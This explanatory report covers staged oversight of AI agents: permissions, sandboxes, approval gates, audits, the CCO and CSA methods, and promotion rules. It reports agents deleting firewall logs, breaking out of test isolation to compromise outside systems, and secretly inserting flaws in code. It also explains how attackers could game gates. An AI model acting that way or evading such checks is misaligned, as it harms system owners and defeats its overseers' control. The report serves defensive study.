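
With deny-by-default permissions, an agent can use only the tools, accounts and destinations that someone has approved. This is most disruptive in the first weeks, when the agent keeps needing things that nobody has added to the list. The agent can still do harm through approved tools. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a company lets an agent write to every part of its computers' file systems so that it can install security patches. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", the agent deletes the logs, because its permissions allow it.

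Approvals can also become outdated. In another scenario, an agent that handles customer support tickets has its permissions checked only at start-up. After an attacker compromises its scheduling tool, the agent can still use sensitive account functions. The agencies recommend checking permissions for every request and issuing credentials that expire when the job ends.

A sandbox, which Codex uses by default, limits what a bad action can damage. Engineers have to build and maintain it, and the agent can't do work that depends on outside services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a strict version. At launch, the agent's terminal could send requests only to download images, certain datasets and associated information. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory so that attackers couldn't use it to extract data. It wrote that it might revisit both restrictions.

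A sandbox doesn't prevent harm from work that later leaves it, such as faulty code that a developer merges into a product. A sandbox's isolation can also fail. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, refers to an incident in which agents in a cybersecurity test compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring.

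Spending limits cap H. If an agent can spend at most $500 a day and someone checks the account every evening, runaway purchases cost at most $500, and the cutoff for a $2 review rises to 0.4%. Over an unchecked three-day weekend, the same limit allows a loss of $1,500. Large legitimate purchases have to wait for approval, and the limit doesn't prevent harmful actions that cost almost nothing, such as emailing a confidential file to the wrong person.

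The same idea works for data. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice. Such a limit wouldn't protect a password, because it is only a few bytes long.

Delayed execution holds an action for a set time so that someone can cancel it. If the delay costs D and people cancel a share q of harmful actions in time, it is worthwhile when

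p > D / (qH).

Suppose an hour's delay costs $0.10 and people notice one harmful action in four during that time. For a $5,000 harm, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.008%, a fifth of the cutoff for a $2 review. A delay can therefore make sense for actions that aren't risky enough to review. But it doesn't help if no one checks the queue, and it can do harm during an outage, when the repair is urgent. For deletions, the company can avoid most of the waiting by hiding the records immediately and erasing them a month later.

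Human approval can catch harms that nobody wrote a rule for, but it takes the reviewer's time and stops the agent's work until the reviewer answers. Reviewers can also approve a harmful action because they lack the context to recognise it or are tired of prompts. OpenAI went beyond asking for approval for some of ChatGPT agent's most sensitive work. For example, when the agent was using its visual browser in an email or bank account, a "Watch Mode" paused it whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

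ChatGPT agent also had to recognise when to ask the user for confirmation. In OpenAI's tests it asked in 91% of the relevant cases, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked every time before financial transactions and changes to editing permissions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. A separate gate can require confirmation even if the agent doesn't ask, as long as the gate detects the action.

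The company in the running example could combine these restrictions on its first day. The agent could read and edit files freely in a sandbox and push code to its own working branch. Pushes anywhere else would need approval. Deletions would stay recoverable for 30 days, cloud spending would be capped at $50 a day, and the agent would have no credentials for the customer database. Most of these settings don't depend on the gate's risk score, so they would still limit the damage even if the score turned out to be worthless.

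### When blocking does the damage

Stopping to ask is usually safe before an operation starts. Halfway through, it can leave a system in a worse state than finishing would.

Suppose the agent is migrating an online shop's orders to a new database. It has taken the shop offline and moved half the orders when the gate stops the next command. Neither database is complete, so the shop can't reopen. If the outage costs $100 a minute and a reviewer takes 20 minutes to respond, the review costs $2,002 instead of $2. With a potential harm of $5,000, the cutoff rises from 0.04% to 40%. At a 1% risk, letting the command run has an expected cost of $50, far less than the cost of waiting for review.

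A gate shouldn't simply become more lenient during urgent operations, because an agent or an attacker could then start one to get a dangerous command through. For a database migration, it is safer to review the whole plan, including the commands for undoing it, before the first step. Engineers can also run the changes as a single transaction, so that the database automatically returns to its original state if the migration is interrupted. If the migration is too large for that, they can mark points where the agent can stop safely and approve in advance the commands for undoing the changes from each one.

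OpenAI warns about a similar problem with Astra's safeguards. A monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and sometimes stops legitimate work, including long-running tasks. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for API customers the task stops. A customer using the API for a migration would therefore need a way to recover that doesn't depend on the same agent.

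### Agents are less safe at the start of a session

An agent's behaviour can change during a session, which might be a reason to vary the oversight settings too. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) tested whether agents respond differently to a harmful request after doing ordinary work. They wrote 400 harmful requests for 16 simulated environments such as banking, healthcare and coding. Each agent received every request at the start of a session and again after up to 20 ordinary tasks. A language model then judged whether the agent had done, or intended to do, anything harmful.

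The table gives the share of harmful requests that each agent handled safely.

| Model | No earlier tasks | After 1 | After 5 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 38.8% | 55.1% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 45.6% | 57.6% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 62.2% | 74.8% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 60.2% | 62.8% | 67.4% |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.8% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
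| Gemma-4-26B | 82.9% | 87.7% | 90.0% | 91.8% |

All seven models became safer, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Adding a safety instruction to the prompt made them safer throughout but didn't close the gap. On two other benchmarks, 20 ordinary tasks also raised the average safety rate, by 23 and 8 points.

The cause is less clear. When Sun and colleagues kept the ordinary requests but replaced the agent's answers with random text, every model still became safer, by 11 to 87 points. They suggest that a series of ordinary requests puts the model more firmly in the role of an agent, which makes it more cautious. But with random answers in their history, six of the seven models also did worse on an ordinary test of tool use, so some of the extra safety may come from agents doing less. With their real answers, scores on the same test changed by only −3 to +8 points, so reduced activity is a less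 likely explanation for the main result.

Sun and colleagues also use the terms "cold start" and "warm-up", but their finding concerns how far an agent is into a session, not missing calibration data. Their cold start recurs in every new session, even if the company has years of labelled episodes, so an agent that opens a new session for every job never gets past it. An agent that has completed 20 tasks in a session may be safer, but its gate still has no dangerous cases from which to set a threshold.

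The results give some support for extra strictness at the start of a session. Sun and colleagues recommend having the agent complete five to ten ordinary tasks before users can give it risky requests. They describe this as almost free, although someone must supply suitable tasks and the agent must run them in each session. A company could get some of the same benefit by blocking irreversible actions until the agent has finished a few read-only tasks.

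The adjustment should be modest. Over 20 tasks, the share of harmful requests that the agents didn't handle safely fell by 30% to 55%. In the cost rule, halving the risk has the same effect as halving the harm from $10,000 to $5,000, which is a small change compared with the differences between kinds of action. After 20 tasks, the safest model still failed on 8.2% of harmful requests.

A long session also shouldn't lead to looser settings than usual. An attacker could send a few ordinary requests first, and other researchers have shown that gradually escalating a conversation can make models less safe. The experiment tested only openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters, and only with harmful requests from users, so agents that overstep an innocent request may behave differently.

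### The same choice before a model's release

AI developers face a similar decision when they can't establish whether a new model has a dangerous capability. They can release it with ordinary safeguards until they have proof of the capability, or apply stronger safeguards until they can rule it out. The possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it can justify a burdensome precaution.

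In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, although it hadn't determined that the model needed it. The standard requires stronger protection against theft of the model and against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the standard for any model that had reached a set capability threshold, or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be far enough below that threshold. Missing evidence therefore led to stricter protection, as it does under a conservative default.

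Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards before Claude Opus 4 was in its final form. Its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model hadn't needed them, but the company expected that an upcoming one might. Starting early gave it time to test the safeguards before they became essential. The safeguards added moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic kept the option of removing or adjusting them if further tests showed that Claude Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold.

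OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of "High". OpenAI cautioned that its tests gave only a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. Many failed attempts to find a capability are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of clean trials of a routine action. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way, again reporting in the system card that it had no definitive evidence.

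NTI's *Risky Business* praised the decision to act before there was proof, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on the system card, objected that OpenAI's "High" standard for security was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it. Both points can be right, because a precautionary label reduces risk only through the safeguards that come with it.

The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI was still developing. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in the model. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI restricted Astra's network and tool access, monitored all its uses as an agent, and paused only the internal work that didn't yet meet the stricter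 controls. Even so, OpenAI reported later that month that a significant number of training and evaluation jobs remained on hold.

On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, the model had built a working attack that broke out of a hardened browser. If OpenAI had waited to reach that conclusion before tightening its controls, it might have worked with Astra under weaker ones for another 25 days. It planned to release the model with safeguards it expected to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and to keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

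## How can a gate learn while it is already making decisions?

A running gate produces new evidence every day, but its decisions determine which evidence the company gets. If the gate blocks an action, nobody finds out what the action would have done. The company can label an allowed action as harmful only if someone notices the harm or audits the action. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

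### What the allowed actions leave out

Suppose the company's gate blocks every call that scores 0.5 or more and allows the rest, and the agent makes 10,000 calls in a month. The figures are invented, and the company doesn't know those in the last column.

| Risk score | Decision | Calls | Dangerous calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Allowed | 9,500 | 2 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Allowed | 400 | 8 |
| 0.5 or more | Blocked | 100 | 30 |

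The agent proposed 10,000 calls, of which 40 were dangerous. The gate missed 10 of those, so its miss rate is 25%. If the engineers audited all 9,900 allowed calls, they would find those 10 and estimate that 0.1% of the agent's calls are dangerous, when the true share is 0.4%. The estimate is low because the gate has removed most of the dangerous calls from the sample. A more effective gate would therefore make the agent look safer and the gate itself seem less necessary.

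The allowed calls aren't enough to calculate the miss rate either, because it also depends on how many of the 100 blocked calls were dangerous. The miss rate would be 9% (10/110) if all of them were and 100% if none were.

In practice, nobody audits 9,900 calls a month. If people happened to notice two of the ten calls the gate missed, and the company counted every block as a success, it would estimate a miss rate of 2/102, or about 2%. A gate retrained on those records would mostly learn to repeat its own decisions, including the mistakes.

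### Shadow mode and random audits

In shadow mode, the new gate scores each action and records what it would have decided, but a person or an older gate makes the actual decision. Some actions that the new gate would have blocked therefore run, and the company can observe their effects. Engineers can also use the recorded scores to work out which actions the new gate would have blocked at any other threshold. But an action that the person or older gate refuses still has no outcome, and the agent never has to react to the new gate's blocks.

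*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes an even more cautious start, in which the agent at first observes a person and produces no outputs. This is very safe, but a gate has nothing to score until the agent starts proposing actions.

Random audits still work once the gate is making decisions. Reviewers can check all 100 blocked calls in the example and judge which would have been harmful, perhaps by running some in a sandbox. The engineers might audit each allowed call with a probability of 50% if it scores from 0.3 to 0.5 and 5% if it scores lower. That comes to about 675 audits, which would find about four dangerous calls.

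Four in 675 is 0.6%, six times the true share among allowed calls, because the audits concentrate on the riskier ones. To correct for this, the engineers weight each dangerous call by the inverse of its audit probability πᵢ:

estimated number of misses = sum of 1/πᵢ over the dangerous calls found

A missed call that had a 50% chance of being found counts as two, and one that had a 5% chance counts as 20. In general, a missed call with probability πᵢ of being found counts as 1/πᵢ when it is found, so it contributes one on average. With eight missed calls at 50% and two at 5%, the expected estimate is 8 × 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.05 × 20 = 10 misses. Since 30 dangerous calls were blocked, this gives the correct miss rate of 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%.

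The estimate is right on average but unreliable in any single month, with a standard error of about seven misses. After a year at the same rates, the expected estimate would be 120 misses, with a standard error of about 24. Auditing 10% of all allowed calls would take more work, about 990 audits a month, and give a larger monthly standard error of 9.5 misses.

Every allowed call must have some chance of an audit. If the engineers stopped auditing scores below 0.3, they would never count the two misses there, and nothing in their results would show that any were missing. They also need to fix the audit probabilities in advance and draw the sample at random. If reviewers pick whatever looks suspicious, nobody knows what weights to use.

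### Actions to keep blocked

The company could learn more by letting a random few of the blocked calls run. But 30% of them are dangerous, so if each harm costs $500, each one allowed to run costs $150 on average. A reviewer can usually supply a label for $2. Letting blocked calls run makes sense only if the harm is small and reversible and nobody can judge the call by reading it. Restarting an unused test server is one example.

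Some actions should never run just to produce a label. These include sending private data or passwords outside the company, deleting records together with their only backup, paying outsiders, and anything that could hurt people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The agent also shouldn't be able to switch off logging or change the gate's rules, since that could destroy the evidence the company is trying to collect. Labels for all of these actions have to come from reviewers, sandboxes and synthetic cases.

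### Adjusting caution after each loss

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), a method that becomes stricter after a harmful outcome and looser after a harmless one. The agent proposes several actions, always including a cautious baseline such as doing nothing or asking a person, and scores how useful each would be. Several overseers, which can be small language models or simple rules, also score every action.

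The penalty for an action is its total distance from the baseline in the overseers' scores:

penalty(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(baseline)|

Here qᵢ is the score from overseer i. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action, only to score a risky one differently from the baseline. CCO then chooses the action with the highest value of

usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the company's agent has finished a bug fix and has three options. The numbers are invented.

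| Action | Usefulness | Penalty | Value at λ = 0.2 | Value at λ = 1 | Value at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the developer (baseline) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Push to the working branch | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Push to the main branch | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −1.1 |

The agent pushes to the main branch at λ = 0.2 and to its working branch at λ = 1. At λ = 2 there is a tie, which CCO breaks in favour of the baseline, so the agent asks the developer.

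After each decision, someone or something reports a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (harm). CCO updates λ by

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where α is the target loss rate and η the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. One harm therefore cancels out 19 harmless decisions, which corresponds to one harm in 20.

The update comes from conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. It guarantees a long-run loss rate of at most α, even if the work changes or an adversary chooses the situations. The guarantee requires the decision rule to be "eventually safe", meaning that above some value of λ, average losses stay at or below a safe level over every window of a fixed length. CCO meets this condition if there are finitely many situations and actions, the baseline never causes harm, and the overseers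 give every other action a positive penalty, because the agent then always chooses the baseline when λ is high enough.

Both requirements can fail for a coding agent. Stopping halfway through a database migration may be the most harmful option, so it can't serve as the baseline. If the overseers can't see that a repository is public, they may score a leak the same as the baseline. If they do, the leak has no penalty, and no value of λ can prevent it.

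### How loose is the bound in the first 100 decisions?

Let λ₀ be the starting value and λ̄ a value at which the agent always chooses the baseline. After n decisions, Overman and Bayati prove that

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n.

Suppose λ̄ is 2 and the company starts at λ₀ = 0 with the same target and step size as before. After 100 decisions, the extra term is (20 + 1)/100, or 21 percentage points, so the bound is 26%. This allows up to 26 harmful actions, compared with five at the target rate. The bound falls to 7.1% after 1,000 decisions and 5.2% after 10,000.

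This bound is nearly exact. Overman and Bayati construct a case in which the agent keeps preferring a harmful action until λ reaches λ̄. With the numbers above, the first 22 decisions would all cause harm, and three more harms would follow by the hundredth decision, for a total of 25.

The company can avoid this problem by starting cautiously, at λ₀ = 2.1, the highest value the theorem allows here. The extra term is then zero and the bound is 5% from the first decision. But to choose this value, the company must know λ̄, which depends on how well the overseers recognise harm. If a harmful action is 0.7 more useful than the baseline and has a penalty of only 0.01, λ must reach 70 to stop it. If the company started at 2.1 in that case, the bound would guarantee nothing until about the 716th decision.

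CCO assumes that the baseline causes no loss, so it can learn without data on what a blocked action would have done. It still requires the loss from every action that runs. If people notice only half of all harms, CCO keeps the noticed rate near 5%, but the true rate can reach 10%. Late reports also weaken the bound. If harms can take up to 50 decisions to be reported, the bound for the first 100 decisions rises from 26% to 76%.

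Random audits, weighted as before, can keep the reported losses correct on average. But if the company audits one decision in ten, each harm it finds counts as ten, which makes λ fluctuate. By the formula for noisy feedback, this would add about 12 percentage points to the bound at 95% confidence, even after 10,000 decisions.

### Testing CCO on sabotaged code

In the main experiment, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues. It spent the most effort on one patch, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in that patch. The other two never had planted flaws, and the lowest-effort patch was the baseline. Ten overseers, all running the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, each reviewed a patch alongside four randomly chosen files from the project.

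| Rule | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

CCO stayed close to its target or below it throughout. When the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, it stayed within about two points of the target, while the rate for an adaptive voting rule rose well above it. But CCO received feedback on whether each patch it chose was sabotaged immediately after choosing it, which was possible because the researchers had planted the flaws. With that feedback, CCO tends to reach its target even if the overseers are poor, and it did so with a single overseer. Better overseers mainly let more useful work through.

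The benefit was also small. At the 5% target, CCO solved about seven more issues than the baseline but deployed 15 flawed patches. A company would not accept that trade if each flaw could expose customer data.

In one game from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games with labels for unethical choices, CCO had violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7% for targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. Each run had only 100 steps, which Overman and Bayati suggest is too few to reach the strictest target. They also say CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It keeps lowering λ while nothing goes wrong, so it may be at its most permissive when the first serious danger occurs.

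### Waiting for evidence before acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) presents a method, CSA, that releases no answers at first. Khosravi and Huo designed it for specialist language models in places such as hospitals. In their example, an assistant answers clinical questions and an automatic verifier checks each answer against rules on dosage and guidelines. The hospital wants at most a fraction α of released answers to fail the check.

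CSA considers 15 possible thresholds and tracks the evidence about each one with an e-process, a running number that starts at 1 and can't become negative. If the hypothesis being tested is true, the expected value of the e-process is at most 1 whenever someone decides to stop and look. Here the hypothesis is that the threshold is unsafe, so a large value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

Each new answer multiplies the e-process for a threshold by

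1 − b × X,

where b is the size of a bet. X is 1 − α if the threshold would release the answer and the answer fails the check, −α if it would release the answer and the answer passes, and 0 if it would withhold the answer. With α = 5% and b = 0.5, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1.025 and a failure by 0.525. If exactly 5% of the answers fail, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the evidence doesn't grow on average.

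The e-process for an unsafe threshold has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ, a result known as Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore check the e-process after every answer and stop whenever it likes. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check gives an unsafe threshold another chance to pass by luck.

With δ = 5%, testing a single threshold would require evidence of 20. CSA requires about 493 because it tests 15 thresholds and allows for later restarts. With the fixed bet above, reaching that level takes 252 passes in a row, and each failure adds about 26 to the number of passes needed. If the true failure rate is 2%, certification takes roughly 550 answers. CSA instead adjusts its bets based on the results so far. It then uses the most permissive threshold it has certified, or keeps withholding everything if it has certified none.

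The verifier checks every answer, including those CSA withholds, so evidence can grow even while CSA releases nothing. This avoids the selective-labels problem but requires a check that works before release. A dosage rule can check an unreleased answer, but a company may have to run a database command to learn what it does. Khosravi and Huo also calibrate the confidence score on separate labelled answers before launch, so their method starts with some labels.

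### Comparing the two guarantees

| | CCO | CSA |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average loss over all decisions | Failure rate among released answers |
| At the start | Acts at once, at the chosen λ | Releases nothing until the evidence suffices |
| Certainty | Holds for every sequence, with a large early allowance | Holds at every moment with high probability, with an allowance that shrinks |
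| Feedback | The loss from each action taken | A verdict on every answer, released or not |
| Main assumptions | A harmless baseline that the overseers can distinguish from other actions | A calibrated score, limited drift and a correct verifier |

The difference in the first row matters a lot for a cautious gate. Suppose an agent under CCO chooses the baseline in 90 of 100 decisions. A 5% loss rate over all decisions allows five harms among the other ten, so half of the non-baseline actions could be harmful. CSA prevents this by leaving withheld answers out of the calculation. Neither method limits the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that get through.

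CSA's limit is also looser early on. It is α plus a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers, plus another for drift. The shrinking term includes a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If the constant were 1, this term would add about 22 percentage points after 100 released answers at δ = 5%, close to CCO's 21. But CSA first requires evidence for the threshold, so it should cause less harm while it is learning.

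Khosravi and Huo tested CSA on eight sets of medical, legal, financial, scientific and mathematical questions. In their main comparison, it released between 29% and 72% of the answers, and its final failure rate was below the target in every set. The failure rate never exceeded the limit in 480 simulated streams or in 100 replays of streams in which the researchers kept retraining the model. The targets in the main comparison were between 5% and 25%, which is far too high for an agent that can delete records.

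The abstract claims that CSA was the only method tested that both kept to the limit and released something in every condition. In the 16 conditions with deliberately hostile changes in the order of questions, CSA never broke the limit, but in nine of them it stayed within the limit only by releasing nothing.

### Learning from approvals

Few companies have a verifier that can judge every action, but most have a record of what their staff approved. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) uses approvals and denials to learn how much risk a person tolerates. Each action x has a hidden tolerance score f(x), and the person approves it with probability Φ(f(x)), where Φ converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero means a 50% chance of approval.

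The gate estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar actions have similar scores. If the person lets the agent write to the source folder, the gate also expects approval for writing to the test folder. If they refuse a command that deletes a database table, it becomes more cautious about one that empties a table. With an estimated score μ and uncertainty σ, the predicted chance of approval is

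Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).

Suppose the gate allows actions with at least a 90% predicted chance of approval. An estimated score of 2 gives a 96% chance if the estimate's standard deviation, σ, is 0.5, so the gate allows the action, but only 81% if σ is 2, so the gate asks for approval. It blocks actions with a very low chance of approval and asks about any tool it hasn't encountered before. It gives more weight to recent decisions than to old ones because people's tolerance changes.

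Ou tested this on 1,500 simulated decisions and repeated the test with six random seeds. In the validation phase, the gate decided 68% of the actions itself and agreed with the simulated person on 97.3% of those. It asked 508 questions in the last 940 decisions, while a gate that always asks would have asked 940. The simulated person followed the same approval model that the gate assumed, so real people would probably be harder to predict.

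Questioning the person only about actions the gate was unsure of worked no better than asking the same number of questions at random. The gate was right on 76.5% of borderline decisions, compared with 78.4% for random questions. Once the gate's confidence about a type of action was high, the person got no more questions about it, so the gate couldn't be corrected when they changed their mind. This is another case of the selective-labels problem, and random audits would help here too.

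A gate that predicts approval perfectly can still allow dangerous actions, because people may approve prompts without reading them. If someone approved 95% of actions regardless of content, the gate would predict a 95% chance of approval for every action and allow them all, including the dangerous ones. Even a careful person may approve a dangerous action because they don't know a crucial fact, such as that a repository is public.

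People's attitudes to risk are also hard to learn from their answers. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns that their judgements are unreliable and vary between areas of life, so someone's tolerance for messy file edits may be a poor guide to their tolerance for deletions. Ou treats growing permissiveness as growing trust, but the gate can't distinguish trust from fatigue, so it will become more lenient if a tired developer starts clicking faster. The company could keep audits by a second person separate from the approvals, and enforce its most important rules whatever the gate has learned.

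### Learning without any labels

A gate can also try to learn from its own decisions. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) tested detectors that do this by saving the inputs that look most unfamiliar and comparing new inputs with them. When there are no OOD inputs, such a detector still saves slightly unusual ordinary inputs as examples of OOD. Similar ordinary inputs then look more suspicious, so the detector saves more of them.

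If a share ρ of the saved examples is wrong, and the next one saved has a chance a + b × ρ of being wrong, then ρ settles at a/(1 − b) when b is below 1. With a = 2%, it settles at 4% if b is 0.5, but at 40% if b is 0.95, which is about the measured value. If b is 1 or more, the entire collection eventually becomes wrong.

When OOD inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the saved "OOD" examples were ordinary inputs. The detectors' AUROC was 0.163 lower on average than if they had never updated. Balachandran limited this mislabeling by judging each candidate against a fixed set of old examples instead of the growing collection. The share of mislabeled examples then never exceeded 11.1%, but the detector ranked inputs no better than one that never updated.

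Never updating a gate also has a drawback, because its calibration can become outdated. Detectors calibrated once on training data for a 10% false alarm rate had an actual rate of 19.4% after ordinary inputs became more varied.

The proposed correction, CDC, recalibrates the threshold on new, unlabeled inputs. Suppose at most 5% of them are OOD. If the detector flags the highest-scoring 9.5% of all inputs, it flags at most 9.5/95, or 10%, of the ordinary ones, even if every flagged input is ordinary. In general, to flag at most a share α of ordinary inputs, the detector can flag a share α × (1 − π) of all inputs, where π is an upper estimate of the OOD share. The detector estimates π by comparing the new inputs with the old calibration set, and flags slightly fewer inputs to allow for sampling error.

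CDC kept the false alarm rate within the 10% target in all 1,695 test conditions affected by drift, with an average of 4.2%. In the median condition, it caught 67% as many OOD inputs as a detector calibrated with perfect information.

No method without labels could do much better in the worst case, because a change in ordinary work can look exactly like the arrival of OOD inputs. Suppose 5% of new inputs are OOD and resemble the most unusual tenth of ordinary inputs. The two groups together make up 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of the stream. If all of these inputs were ordinary, the detector could flag only 10% of the stream without breaking its limit. The two situations look the same without labels, so the detector can catch at most 10/14.5, or 69%, of the OOD inputs.

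These experiments used features from images, text and documents, not agents' actions. They also concern unfamiliarity, not danger.

### What a warm-up buffer must contain

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DART, an image detector that keeps two running averages, one for familiar images and one for out-of-distribution (OOD) images. DART scores each new image by which average it is closer to, then uses its own classification to update the averages. It needs enough images to form two groups before it can start, so Lee and colleagues call a cold start from one image "not well-defined" and fill a small warm-up buffer first.

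They tried buffers of 10, 20 and 200 images before processing images one at a time. On one OOD collection, of texture photographs, the AUROC was 0.816 with a buffer of 10 and 0.904 with 20. On another, of places, it was 0.518 with a buffer of 10, which is close to chance, and only 0.761 with 200. Processing images in batches of 200 gave 0.963 on the same collection.

DART doesn't use labels, but half of the images in every buffer were OOD. A company can't arrange that balance without knowing which cases are OOD. If one call in 1,000 is OOD, the company would need about 10,000 calls to collect ten OOD ones, and someone would have to pick them out. In a separate test in which 90% of the images were familiar throughout, the AUROC fell to 0.703. It was 0.962 when DART first received five balanced batches and then updated its averages slowly.

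A detector that labels its own examples can also mistake familiar inputs for OOD ones and vice versa. DART regularly checks for this, but the check failed when the familiar images were much more distorted than the OOD ones. The AUROC then fell to about 0.003, meaning DART almost always ranked familiar images as more suspicious than OOD ones. Reviewing a few examples of each kind would have exposed the reversal.

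## What evidence should end the warm-up?

During the warm-up, people review most of what the agent does while the company gathers evidence. A promotion rule defines in advance what evidence will let the agent act with less review. The company in the running example needs a separate rule for each type of task, because a thousand acceptable pushes to a working branch are almost no evidence of how the agent would handle a database deletion. The company might end the warm-up for pushes after a month but never end it for deletions.

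### Slow promotion and fast demotion

The Digital Apprentice, Weber and Taneja's framework, grants autonomy one skill at a time. After the initial observation stage, the agent writes isolated drafts, and a person reviews all of them. It then proposes outputs that a person must approve, and finally works alone under monitoring. A person's authorisation is enough to start the drafting stage. To move up after that, the agent has to meet these conditions over a window of consecutive outputs:

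- People corrected a smaller share of outputs than they did three windows earlier.
- That share is also no higher than a fixed limit.
- If the company has a validated quality scorer, enough of the outputs score above an acceptable level.
- A person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

If the share that people correct must be lower than it was three windows ago, an agent that was perfect from the start can never move up, because its share can't fall below zero. The company could waive this requirement when both windows are already within the fixed limit.

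A low correction rate may also mean that reviewers have stopped reading carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, in which someone occasionally plants a known mistake to see whether the reviewer catches it. In their scheme, demotion is automatic if the correction rate gets too high or the work looks too unfamiliar. Their pilot measured the quality of written answers on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with a language model as the judge, but it didn't test the promotion rule.

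Other designs also make demotion easier than promotion. In *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, any team member can demote the AI without formal approval. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it keeps failing. Making demotion easier makes sense because a mistaken demotion leads to some extra reviews, while a mistaken promotion can cause harm.

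In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) tested a rule of this kind on 100 simulated runs. At each step, the agent had a readiness score based on trust, stability and risk. The agent moved up one level after three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the boundary of its current level, and could move down only when its score fell by more than 0.10 in a single step.

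Shihab and colleagues' rule cut the agent's authority in the same step when readiness collapsed suddenly, while a rule that needed three low scores in a row took two steps longer. But when they spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, their rule reacted only in the four runs that still contained one large drop. On average, the agent had more authority than its score justified for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 under the three-score rule. Simulated scores can't show how real agents behave, but this flaw is in the rule itself, because a score that falls by 0.05 at every step never triggers it. The company needs to demote its agent when performance is poor, even if the decline was gradual.

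### AWS's four tiers

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a more detailed design, in which every new agent starts in the lowest tier, however well it did in tests.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0–40 | Read and list |
| T2 | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
| T3 | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
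| T4 | 91–100 | Everything, with audits afterwards |

The score covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. To move up a tier, the agent must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole window. That threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, while the demotion threshold is the bottom of the tier. This gap keeps an agent near a boundary from repeatedly switching tiers.

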